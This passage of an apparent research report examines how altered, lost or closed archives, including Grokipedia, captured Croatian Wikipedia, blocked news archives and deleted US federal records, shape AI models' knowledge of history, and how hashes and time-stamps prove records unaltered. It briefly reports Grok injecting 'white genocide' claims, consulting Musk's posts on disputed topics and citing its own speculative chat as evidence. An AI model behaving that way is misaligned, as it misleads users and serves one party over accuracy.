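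Hadad and colleagues also mapped who does what to whom in articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that the two encyclopedias gave largely the same account. The two differed in framing, with Grokipedia's opening sections using more praise or more language of conflict on some topics. The similarity is only limited reassurance, given how much descriptions mattered in the bushfire experiment. Triedman and Mantzarlis also warn that their similarity score can miss a single altered word that changes the meaning of an event.

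### Grokipedia's sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources they consider unreliable and a shorter blacklist of the worst. The table gives the share of articles that cite at least one blacklisted source. The figures come from Triedman and Mantzarlis, except the 2.0%, which is from Mantzarlis as quoted in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

| Articles compared | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
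|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Those without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Those on controversial subjects | 2.0% | 21.7% |

Wikipedia is bound to do well against its own blacklist, but the researchers got a similar result with independent ratings. By those ratings, the lowest-quality sites' share of citations was three times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. Grokipedia also cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, 2,903 times, so a government's account of an event can get into an American company's encyclopedia without anyone planting it there. Together, these sites still make up a tiny fraction of Grokipedia's citations.

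About a thousand citations led to conversations with Grok itself. The article Grok wrote on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, supported a claim about a food-contamination scandal by citing a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt". In that chat, Grok had described its findings as partly speculative.

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, looked for a political tilt in the news outlets that each encyclopedia cites. They compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with Grokipedia's versions. Grokipedia's versions had more words but only about 21 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that Grok had extensively rewritten 66% of them. Where the two versions differed most, Grokipedia's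 sources were further to the right, and history was among the subjects with the largest shifts. The rewritten articles still cited mostly left-leaning outlets. The political ratings apply to whole outlets and reflect US politics, so they reveal little about an article on a massacre in Guinea, for example.

### Whose politics?

Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that Grokipedia's creators chose this shift, but they can't confirm it because xAI has not published Grok's instructions. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, give a reason to doubt it. They used a language model to estimate whether each sentence in the biographies of 1,614 US politicians, from Andrew Jackson onwards, seemed to be written by a supporter of conservatives or of liberals. In their February sample, Grokipedia's version seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans,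 but for only 53% of Democrats.

The politicians' own views explained the asymmetry. Among the 1,022 who had voted in Congress, those with more conservative voting records had biographies that appeared more conservative on both sites, and the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Liberal politicians' biographies moved left there and conservatives' moved right. Grok may be writing about each politician as that politician's supporters would. If it treats generals and governments the same way, its article on a massacre could favour whichever side the article is about. That would be a serious fault in a reference work, but a different one from serving its owner.

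Koch and Posztos also tested directly whether the owner's interests played a role. They found that 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 received no clear extra shift compared with 31 in similar races without its money, but the sample is too small to exclude a modest effect. Their classifier also cannot distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who just describes the politician's positions in more detail.

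None of these comparisons tested whether Grokipedia's accounts of past events are true. The evidence on that so far is individual cases. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found an entry that falsely claimed DiResta's team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. Adair, a journalism professor, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of Adair, only seven of them outright inventions, and none in Wikipedia's 700-word version. At Grokipedia's error rate, a 700-word article would have had four errors. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details on obscure websites that Wikipedia often lacks, which could be valuable for a poorly documented event if someone checked them.

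An assessor could get better evidence by scoring Grokipedia's articles, like a chatbot's answers, against documented and revisionist accounts of the same events. Triedman and Mantzarlis published their copy of the launch-week articles, which could be used for this. Later versions may give different results, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that they seem to depend less on Wikipedia's text.

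### Five months without a correction

An encyclopedia's owner can also damage a record by neglecting it. Grokipedia's readers cannot edit articles, but they can suggest changes for Grok to approve or reject, and at first Grok usually decided within minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the decisions ended around 24 April 2026. They examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no suggestions that Grok had accepted or rejected in the following three months. 13,002 suggestions were waiting in the queue, including one to mention that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. Political caution was evidently not the reason, because reviews had stopped for a second-division football club's page as well as for those of leading politicians.

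To check whether Grok was still making hidden changes to articles, the researchers compared about 480 pages with Internet Archive copies made before and after that date. None of the main text had changed. Other outside copies revealed a fault in Grokipedia's own records. After Grok apparently rewrote much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, the site began to mark as rejected many suggestions it had previously accepted, even where the article still contained the change. This happened to nine of ten accepted corrections to an actress's biography. It looks like a software fault rather than an attempt to deceive, but an assessor who relied on the site's log would have got the article's history wrong.

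When DiResta and Robertson wrote about the halt in editing in August, the owner had not publicly explained it. Adair says editing resumed in late September, but considers the site still a mess. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reports that the company released a new version on 1 October with a redesigned page for following edits live.

The frozen text mattered beyond Grokipedia's own readers because AI systems cited the site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count by the marketing-software firm Ahrefs, which found roughly 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, some 70 times as many. Grokipedia is therefore likely to be one source among many for a well-known event. It could matter more for an obscure person or village with a long Grokipedia article and little other coverage. Similar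 gaps in coverage, known as data voids, expose chatbots to Russian propaganda. The count also doesn't measure how often a chatbot repeated something false.

### Effects on Grok itself

Grokipedia's scale weakens one of Marcus's objections, because it shows that software can rewrite reference text in bulk. By August 2026 the site listed more than 6 million articles. It is less clear whether the result satisfies Musk, since Grok copied much of it from Wikipedia, which he considers biased. The plan's second step was to retrain Grok on the rewritten text. xAI's public summary of Grok 4.5's training data is too general to show whether this has happened, let alone whether it made Grok less accurate.

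The influence that outsiders have seen came through faster routes. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Two months later, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about disputed subjects, and xAI changed Grok's instructions to stop this. Neither episode required anyone to own or rewrite an archive, and users noticed both quickly because Grok was visibly behaving oddly. If Grok learned a belief from altered records, users would find it much harder to notice.

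The available measurements show no sign that owning X had distorted Grok's account of history by the time Grok-3-mini was released. In the HistoricalMisinfo audit, that model failed neutral prompts no more often than its rivals. But it came out before Musk announced the plan, so the result is best used as a baseline. If a current Grok model failed much more often on the same prompts with web search off, while its rivals' failure rates stayed the same, that would be the first good evidence that what Grok learned had changed, although post-training could also be the cause.

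### Capture without a purchase

According to a 2021 report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, a small group of volunteer administrators gained control of the Croatian-language Wikipedia by about 2011, without buying it, and kept control until 2020. They blocked editors who disagreed with them and slanted articles towards the nationalist far right.

Articles on history played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ran a Nazi-allied Croatian state during the Second World War. The article on Jasenovac, where the Ustasha murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, described it as a collection and labour camp. In 2013, long before the Foundation published its report, Croatia's education minister advised pupils not to rely on the site.

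The Foundation owned the servers throughout, so a check on legal ownership would have found nothing wrong. An assessor has to ask who can block editors and who can overrule them. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, compared Croatian Wikipedia with Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in age and size and faced similar pressure but largely avoided capture. They conclude that the Croatian site was a valuable target, that its early administrators were slow to share power, and that it ran more on personal relationships than on formal rules. The study relies on interviews about two communities, so these traits are better treated as warning signs than as a tested formula.

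Wikipedia's free licence also lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and alter the copy. Grokipedia and Ruwiki, a state-approved Russian version, began this way. The original stays intact, but a developer that trains on both will train on many articles twice, in versions that differ mainly in the altered passages.

Repairing a captured encyclopedia is easier than repairing a rewritten archive, since Wikipedia normally keeps every earlier version of an article and a record of who changed it. In 2020 the wider community banned the most prominent administrator in the group that had controlled Croatian Wikipedia, and editors could then see what the group had removed. The repairs do not change models already trained on the old text. Nobody seems to have measured how much those models absorbed, although the dated versions make it possible. An assessor could turn off search and ask about Jasenovac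 in Croatian and in Serbian, comparing models with training cutoffs before and after the repairs. If only the older models called it a labour camp, and mainly in Croatian, the captured encyclopedia would be a likely cause.

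## Judging the loss or closure of an archive

An archive that burns, closes or goes offline usually leaves no record of changes like Wikipedia's edit history, so an assessor has to use what remains to infer what is missing. Researchers have rarely measured how much a particular closure changed any model's answers. An assessor can trace how a loss might affect a model and rule out many losses that could not, but can usually only estimate the effect.

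### Tracing a missing record

A sensible first question is whether the record was ever online. Most archival documents exist only on paper or in unpublished files, so no model has learned from them directly. If a state closes a reading room, historians stop writing the books and articles that would have put the documents' contents online. The effect on models could take decades to appear, and an audit soon after the closure would miss it.

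If the record was online, the assessor should check who copied it and when. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which displays old copies of web pages, use separate crawlers, so a page may be in one and not the other. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, so developers could still train on pages that readers could no longer open. According to the Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine*, one of the organization's data scientists found that the Wayback Machine had preserved about 15% of the vanished pages.

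The remaining documents on a subject are as important as the lost ones. Suppose a corpus contains 75 documents about a police shooting: 50 from a local newspaper, 15 from the police department and 10 from other sources. The department's topic share is 20%. If the newspaper's archive goes offline and the developer uses only newer crawls, the department's share rises to 60% (15 of the remaining 25 documents), even though it has published nothing new. The assessor should read the 10 documents from other sources closely, because they may quote the newspaper's main findings.

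If hardly any reliable text remains, models may fill this data void with the department's version or with details of a better-known shooting.

Training an open model twice, once with the newspaper's pages and once without, would give better evidence. Researchers have removed documents from training data in experiments, but nobody seems to have done so to simulate the closure of a real archive. Comparing existing models from before and after the closure is cheaper but less conclusive.

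### News sites that block the Internet Archive

In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. By May the count was 382, according to *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026). Of those 382 sites, 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States.

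The count rose by 59% in four months, but part of the rise comes from the method. Deck and Tameez found some of the 141 additional sites by checking files outside the original list. They also added a crawler called Heritrix to their search, so a site that had always blocked only Heritrix would first have been counted in May. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says it doesn't use one of the crawler names they searched for, so a site that disallows only that name may not be blocking anything.

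The number of sites also exaggerates the number of decisions. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain, owned about 200 of the 241 sites in January, and Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* infers that the company made one decision for all of them. Many of the other sites belong to four other companies among the country's seven largest local news publishers. An inventory of record holders is therefore more informative if it lists these five companies than if it lists all 382 addresses.

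Some blocks are much stronger than others. A robots.txt file is only a request, but *The New York Times* also uses technical measures to keep the Archive's crawlers out. *The Guardian* has arranged for the Archive to leave its articles out of the tools that software uses to fetch pages in bulk, while its home and topic pages remain in the Wayback Machine. Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register* there gets a message that the address has been excluded. Exclusion is the most serious kind of block for a historian because it also hides copies the Archive made years ago.

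The publishers say they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive without permission. A *Times* spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access" to the newspaper's content. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn of *The Guardian*, who was more worried about the Archive's interface for software and called the Wayback Machine itself "less risky".

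No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles by this route. But the fear has some basis. Reddit has said it confirmed cases of AI companies scraping its data from the Wayback Machine, according to the blog post *Internet Archive at Risk AI Scraping*. Text from the Archive also appears in C4, a public training corpus built from a 2019 crawl. *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart* (2023), an analysis of C4 by *The Washington Post*, ranked the Wayback Machine 187th among some 15 million sites.

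The Internet Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers, and that it limits bulk downloads and watches for scraping. Its terms allow people to use the collections only for research or scholarship. Graham calls the service "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies. More than 200 journalists have signed a statement supporting it. In its FAQ, last updated on 26 June 2026, the Archive described continuing work with publishers but reported no agreement to end the blocks. An assessor can check a newspaper's current position by reading its robots.txt file and searching for its address in the Wayback Machine.

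These blocks probably have little effect on what models learn at present, because a newspaper has to block Common Crawl and AI developers' crawlers separately. Many newspapers do block those crawlers, which can leave state-controlled outlets with a larger share of the text that models learn from.

Blocking the Archive mostly harms the assessor. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared. If a new owner rewrites a newspaper's reports of a shooting, an outsider without an earlier copy may be unable to prove the change, or to distinguish a model's error from a change in its sources. The loss is greater if the newspaper closes. Techdirt counts more than 2,100 American newspapers that have shut since 2004, and some of the titles now blocking the Archive will presumably close too. One journalist who covers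 a part of New York state with little local news told the organisers of a petition that their reporting depends on archived articles from defunct outlets.

### US federal records since 2025

A newspaper owns its articles and may reasonably want to sell them, but federal records belong to the public, so different rules govern what officials may delete. In June 2026 the History, Archives, and Records Preservation Project, an advocacy group that the Organization of American Historians coordinates, published an inventory of the second Trump administration's actions on history. The inventory covers censorship, attacks on institutions, and pressure to teach "patriotic" history. The Reconstruction Era's *Organization of American Historians Report Says That Administration Is Trying to Distort* reprints its opening.

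An assessor can use the list as a source of leads. Its compilers openly campaign against what they call a "war on history", and they do not present the list as complete. Many of its entries concern how officials present the past, not the underlying records. For example, it reports that more than 1,000 items at National Park Service sites have been flagged for review or removal. If the service takes down a panel about slavery, visitors learn less, but a model's account of slavery is unlikely to change, because the deeds and letters that historians used to write the panel still exist, as do their books.

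Deleted data are a more direct loss. Axios' *America stares down erasure of Black history and progress* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Onyx Impact counted 6,769 deleted federal datasets, including data on maternal deaths and sickle cell disease. The count doesn't show how many are permanently lost. In February 2025 Harvard Law School's library released copies of more than 311,000 datasets from the federal catalogue data.gov, and other volunteers saved more. Models probably learned little directly from most of the deleted datasets, since filters tend to remove tables of numbers. They learn about maternal deaths from articles that use the data, so the effect would build up slowly as people stopped writing such articles.

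Officials have also altered datasets without removing them. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) compared current versions of 232 federal health datasets with archived ones. They found substantial changes in 114, including 106 in which the word "gender" had been replaced with "sex". The agencies had disclosed the change in only 15 cases. The two words can refer to different survey questions, so a later reader could misunderstand what people had been asked. The researchers could not have found the changes without outside copies.

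The removal of an archive matters less when others have copied it. According to Unbreaking's timeline *Archives & History*, the CIA stopped publishing its *World Factbook*, a reference work on every country, in February 2026 and removed the old editions from its website. But the *Factbook* was free of copyright, and libraries and websites have copied it for decades, so models will continue to learn from it. The same timeline mentions reports that the University of Delaware had deleted a website of research on local Black history and slavery. Far fewer people are likely to have copied that site, so its removal is more likely to leave a data void, even though it attracted much less attention.

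The National Archives, which preserves federal records, has also lost its permanent head and some of its staff. History News Network reports that Trump dismissed its head, Colleen Shogan, in February 2025 and put Secretary of State Marco Rubio in charge. In February 2026 the agency revealed that James Byron, the head of the Nixon Foundation, had taken over the duties. Boris and Ahlberg (2026) write in *Who Will Tell America’s 250-Year Story?* that the agency has 15% fewer full-time staff, and that a commission which funds the preservation of historical papers has no chair because there is no permanent Archivist. The State Department also dismissed the members of a legally required committee of historians that advises it on publishing diplomatic documents. The National Archives' *FY 2027 NARA Congressional Justification* still lists making historical materials available "to the maximum extent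 feasible" as a goal, but a smaller staff will probably take longer to process them.

The administration says it is correcting distortions. In his March 2025 executive order on American history, Trump asserted that ideology had replaced objective facts over the past decade, and he has spoken of reminding Americans of "our extraordinary heritage" (quoted more fully in OPB's *Trump executive actions show how he wants to reshape U.S. history* (2025)). The Organization of American Historians answers that the order itself plays down slavery and segregation. An assessor can judge the deletions without settling that argument, because people need the records to check either side's account.

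The Trump administration gives legal reasons for resisting the Presidential Records Act. Congress passed the act in 1978, after Watergate, to make White House papers public property and require staff to preserve them. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the act is unconstitutional because it serves no valid legislative purpose, burdens the presidency and intrudes on its independence. Coyle (2026), in *A Constitutional Fight to Preserve History*, describes the lawsuits that followed. In May the federal judge John Bates found the act likely constitutional, noting that presidents, including Trump in his first term, had complied with it for almost 50 years. Former leaders of the National Archives also draw on their own experience to dispute the claimed burden in their *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials* (2026).

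Bates ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, among others, to comply fully with the Presidential Records Act from 26 May (American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026)). The order covers documents on personal devices, but Bates declined to directly restrict the president, the vice president or the National Archives, according to KRDO. The administration appealed, and argues that papers created in the White House belong to Trump (NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026)). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer on 16 October to identify a limit to that claim. The judges do not appear to have ruled since.

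None of this can have affected a current model, because the public cannot request a president's papers until five years after the president leaves office, which for the present administration means 2034. If an aide destroys a memo about why the president ordered a strike, models in 2027 will describe the strike just as they would have if the memo had survived. But models in 2045 may have only speeches, leaks and memoirs to draw on, and no audit will reveal what the memo contained.

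In an earlier case from February 2025, the same judge, Bates, ordered health agencies to restore web pages that they had removed days earlier under another executive order. The agencies restored the pages but added a notice rejecting some of the content as inaccurate. A crawler that visited after that would have collected both the original text and the notice.

### Restricted archives in Russia and China

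American historians can use lawsuits and copies held elsewhere. Scholars of Russia and China more often face archives closed for years and laws that punish people for writing about their contents.

In 2014 a Russian government commission extended the secrecy of many Soviet security-service files to 2044. That year Russia also made it a crime to knowingly spread false information about Soviet actions in the Second World War. In *Memory Laws, Memory Wars* (2018), the historian Nikolay Koposov contrasts such legislation with Western European laws against Holocaust denial, which protect the memory of a state's victims. In his view, the Russian law protects the memory of the state that committed the crimes. In 2016 a court fined Vladimir Luzgin of Perm 200,000 roubles for reposting a text stating that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly invaded Poland in 1939.

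The fine is unlikely to affect most models' accounts of the invasion, which historians have described in many languages. But it may make Russian bloggers more careful, so an assessor should also question models about the invasion in Russian. Models' accounts of lesser-known people are more vulnerable. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Prudovsky learned that officials in Magadan had destroyed a Gulag prisoner's registration card under an unpublished 2014 order that let them discard a card once the prisoner would have turned 80. The Interior Ministry disputed that this was a general practice. For prisoners who left the camps alive, the card was often the only surviving record of where they had been held. Such cards were never on the web, so searching a corpus would not reveal the loss.

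A case from China is closer to an altered training corpus. *Peering down the Memory Hole* (2019), by the historian Glenn Tiffert, compared printed copies of two Chinese law journals from 1956 to 1958 with the versions in online databases that scholars around the world use. The databases lacked 63 articles, many by jurists who had argued for the rule of law and judicial independence and whom the Communist Party then persecuted. Readers of the online versions would find the attacks on these jurists but little of what they had written. A model trained on those versions would learn about the debate from one side, even though every article in its corpus was genuine. It is unknown whether any developer has trained on these databases.

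Tiffert also showed that software could choose articles for removal automatically, so a censor could adjust a digital archive without employing many readers. Database users would see a normal table of contents. Only printed volumes in libraries, some of them outside China, revealed the gaps.

In 2004, China's Foreign Ministry began letting historians read tens of thousands of files from the early decades of Communist rule, but around 2013 it withdrew most of them. Charles Kraus (2016) describes the tightening of Chinese archives in *Researching the History of the People's Republic of China*. Foreign scholars had copied many of the files by then, so work based on them continued to appear, but scholars could no longer check a disputed passage against the original or look for the next document in the folder.

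### Rules that protect archives

Several long-standing rules exist to prevent such losses, and they did not all hold up equally well.

*Legal deposit* requires publishers to give copies of their work to a national library. In the United Kingdom, 2013 regulations extended it to websites, so the British Library can copy *The Guardian* even if the Internet Archive cannot. Readers may consult the copies only inside certain libraries, which also addresses publishers' fear of scraping. The rule remained in force, but a cyberattack in October 2023 took the UK Web Archive offline for well over a year. American deposit rules mostly exempt works that appear only online, unless the Library of Congress demands them. In 2023 an appeals court further weakened the American system by ruling that the government could not make a small publisher hand over books without payment. The local newspapers that block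 the Internet Archive therefore have no comparable public backup.

A retention schedule sets how long an office must keep each type of record. Federal agencies cannot destroy records until the Archivist has invited public comment and approved a schedule. This process still operates, and PolicyRisk's *Government's Spring Cleaning* (2026) describes a batch of proposals that was open for comment until 5 June 2026. But an agency can take records off its website without a schedule. When the administration dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID, the agency's website disappeared without notice, and the watchdog American Oversight warned of possible violations of the law on federal records (American Oversight's *Trump’s Hostile Takeover of the National Archives and Our Nation’s History*). A schedule can also authorise destruction, as the Magadan cards show, and it gives little protection if officials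 write it in secret.

Schedules also depend on the person who approves them, and American law hardly protects the Archivist from dismissal. The president must choose someone for professional qualifications, not politics, but can remove that person at any time if he gives Congress his reasons. Shogan said that nobody had given any. The administration also dismissed the Librarian of Congress, whose institution receives deposited works. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, is contesting her removal in court, and the administration argued in the autumn that she should not stay in office during the appeal (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). Of all the rules, the one on removal did the least to restrain the administration. A fixed term and a requirement to show cause would have made the dismissals harder, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing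 Congress's power to impose such limits.

Copies held abroad have been the best substitute for lost or closed archives. Moscow sent orders to every Soviet republic and received reports from them, so Kyiv holds many documents that Russia keeps secret, and Ukraine opened its own security archives by law in 2015. Lynne Viola used them for *Stalinist Perpetrators on Trial* (2017), a study of secret-police officers whom Stalin's government prosecuted for their part in the Great Terror. But Kyiv lacks the documents that Moscow never sent there, and in 2022 Ukrainian officials reported that a Russian attack had destroyed security-service files in Chernihiv. Copies also depend on the politics of the country that hosts them. The Wilson Center in Washington published many of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's files online. In 2025 President Trump's order to shrink several federal bodies led to most of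 the center's staff being put on leave. The order was unrelated to Chinese history, but an assessor who had counted that collection as a safe foreign copy would have needed to reassess it.

A right of access lets people see records that an archive has preserved. Chinese law opens most archives to the public after 25 years, formerly 30, but it lets officials withhold anything sensitive. The files that the Foreign Ministry withdrew were around 50 years old or older. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to request federal records, and they can sue to enforce it. American Oversight is challenging what it calls an unlawful "FOIA purge policy" at USAID (American Oversight's *Trump Still Wants to Keep Presidential Records Secret* (2026)). Even a successful request usually delivers the documents to one person, and they will not affect any model's account of the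 event unless that person publishes them where crawlers can find them.

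## Proving that a record is old and unaltered

An old copy of a record is useful only if others accept that it is old and unaltered. Researchers found the altered US health datasets by comparing them with outside copies, but an agency could reply that the outsiders had altered theirs. People who make copies can rule out that reply by publishing a digital fingerprint of each copy before any dispute begins. The technique is more than thirty years old and cheap enough to use on billions of documents, but AI developers do not appear to use it on their training text.

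### Reducing a billion records to one number

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from a document and that serves as the document's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes from a document of any length. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash doesn't reveal the text, so an archive can publish hashes of files it has to keep closed.

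A *Merkle tree* combines many hashes into one. Suppose a library holds four reports on a massacre, A, B, C and D:

1. The library hashes each report to get h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D).
2. It joins h(A) to h(B) and hashes the result to get h(AB). It does the same with the other two to get h(CD).
3. It joins h(AB) to h(CD) and hashes the result. This last hash is the *root*.
4. It publishes the root where nobody can change it later, such as in a printed newspaper.

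Years later, a historian wants to check report A. The library supplies the report along with h(B) and h(CD). The historian hashes the report, combines the result with h(B) and then with h(CD), and compares the final hash with the one in the newspaper. If they match, the report existed in exactly this form when the newspaper came out. The historian doesn't have to trust the library or see the other three reports.

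The proof stays short because each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirty hashes are enough for 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) records, so at 32 bytes per hash, a proof for one record among a billion takes 960 bytes.

| Records in the tree | Hashes in one proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |
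| 252.6 billion (the Common Crawl documents behind Olmo 3) | 38 | 1,216 bytes |

### Dating a record without trusting the clerk

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the example of the laboratory notebook, whose sewn, numbered pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A digital file has no pages to examine for signs of tampering. A time-stamping service could sign each document's hash together with the date, but a dishonest service could sign a false date.

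"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes two ways to prevent a time-stamping service from issuing false dates. In the first, each certificate includes data from the one before it, and the service gives every customer the identity of the next customer. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other people already hold. To post-date one, it would need data from requests that nobody has made yet. In the second, the document's hash selects a list of other users who must each sign the date. If a tenth of users are corrupt and the list has 20 names, a forger would need about 10²⁰ attempts to get a list of only corrupt users.

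Checking a long chain of certificates is slow, so *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) replaced the chain with a tree. The paper also suggested printing the tree's root each day in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, began publishing its hashes in *The New York Times* in 1995. To falsify a date afterwards, someone would have to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

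Others have since used Merkle trees on a much larger scale. In 2017 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd combined the hashes of about 750 million Internet Archive files and recorded the root in a single Bitcoin transaction. Browsers such as Chrome require website security certificates to be listed in public logs, which also use Merkle trees and contain billions of entries. A log's operator can prove that a new version still contains everything in the old one, which would be useful for a newspaper archive.

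The usual standard for time-stamps is simpler and requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies how a user sends a hash to a time-stamping authority and gets back a signed token with the time. The user then checks that the token contains the right hash and comes from the right authority. European Union law gives some authorities "qualified" status and presumes that their dates are accurate. The format does not require authorities to link their tokens, so a corrupt authority could sign a false date. An archive that fears its own government could get tokens from authorities in several countries and also publish a root.

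Time-stamps can also become unreliable with age. Haber and Stornetta recommended a hash function by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest that researchers have since broken. Once a function is broken, a forger may be able to prepare two documents with the same hash, stamp one and later produce the other. The remedy is to stamp the record again with a newer method before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected the original advice by explaining that the new stamp must cover both the document and its old certificate, because a stamp on the certificate alone would not rule out such a swap.

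### Signed web archives

An encrypted connection assures a reader that a web page came from a newspaper's site, but it leaves no proof that would convince a third party, and the page itself normally carries no signature. Web archivists therefore sign what they collect. For example, the open-source project Webrecorder has a file format that can package captured pages with their hashes, the archivist's signature and a time-stamp. Harvard Law School's library attached digital signatures to the federal datasets it copied.

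An archivist's signature on a saved news report identifies the archivist, not the newspaper. A dishonest archivist could change the report before signing it, so matching captures from two unconnected archives are much better evidence than one. The assessor should also compare the stored text, not just what a browser displays. In 2017 security researchers showed that outsiders could sometimes change how an old page looked in the Wayback Machine, because the archived copy loaded missing parts from elsewhere.

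### Content credentials and their reach for text

Publishers can also sign their own work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI, maintains a standard for this called Content Credentials. Its technical specification (C2PA, 2026) describes a signed package, or manifest, that contains a hash of the file and statements about who or what made it and how it has changed. If someone then alters the file, it no longer matches the hash.

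C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but most of this activity seems to involve images and video. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, describes only image and video deployments in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), including cameras from Sony and Canon and the daily news broadcast of France Télévisions. The C2PA specification did not support plain text until version 2.3, in December 2025.

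The current version offers three ways to attach credentials to text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A publisher can add invisible characters at the end, put a block in a comment, or place a tag in the header of a web page. All three could easily disappear before the text reaches a training corpus. Software that extracts an article from a page usually discards the header, and cleaning tools often remove unusual characters. Even if the credential survived, its hash would not match if the software had deleted a caption or a line of advertising. A developer would have to check the credential when crawling the page and store the result separately.

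A missing credential means little, since the standard allows people to remove credentials. LinkedIn displays a symbol on images with valid credentials, but removes the credentials from the copies it shows. A valid credential doesn't make a report true. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers without judging the quality of their journalism, so a ministry's news agency could in principle sign its account of a massacre as validly as an independent newspaper could.

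Credentials can also endanger witnesses, because a photograph's full history may reveal where and when someone took it. The specification allows publishers to redact these details if they note that something is missing, but many tools do not yet support this properly. IPTC therefore advises publishers to remove the earlier history and sign a fresh version. This protects the photographer, but the public evidence then begins with the publisher, and readers have to trust the publisher about everything earlier.

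The system's security is also disputed. Independent researchers who formally analysed its core protocols concluded that the specifications do not meet their stated security goals, and advised against relying on them yet for journalism or legal evidence. IPTC writes that recent versions have addressed problems in early ones. Until the dispute is settled, an archive should treat a credential as one piece of evidence and keep its own hashes and copies.

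### Libraries that repair one another's copies

A hash can reveal damage to a record, but repairing it requires a good copy. *Permanent Web Publishing*, by Rosenthal and Reich, describes a prototype called LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), in which many libraries each keep their own copies of online journals. The design deliberately uses far more copies than the expected number of failures requires.

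The libraries' computers regularly compare copies. One library asks a random sample of the others to hash their copies of a journal issue together with a fresh random number, so they can't send back an old hash. If nearly all the results match its own, it does nothing. If nearly all of them differ, it fetches a replacement from another library and checks again. If the vote is split, which may be a sign of an attack, the system alerts a person. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, by Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, also limits how often libraries can vote. In simulations, even a powerful attacker working for years had little chance of causing permanent damage before someone noticed.

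By the mid-2000s about 80 libraries were using LOCKSS, and the publishers of about 2,000 titles had agreed to it. A related archive, CLOCKSS, keeps copies of scholarly publications at 12 institutions around the world. A network of about three dozen libraries has also used the LOCKSS software to preserve US federal documents, which makes it harder for the government to change them quietly.

Voting among libraries protects the version that most of them received, even if that version is incomplete. If the censored Chinese law journals had entered such a system, every library would have agreed on the incomplete version.

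### Old falsehoods, honest corrections and legal erasure

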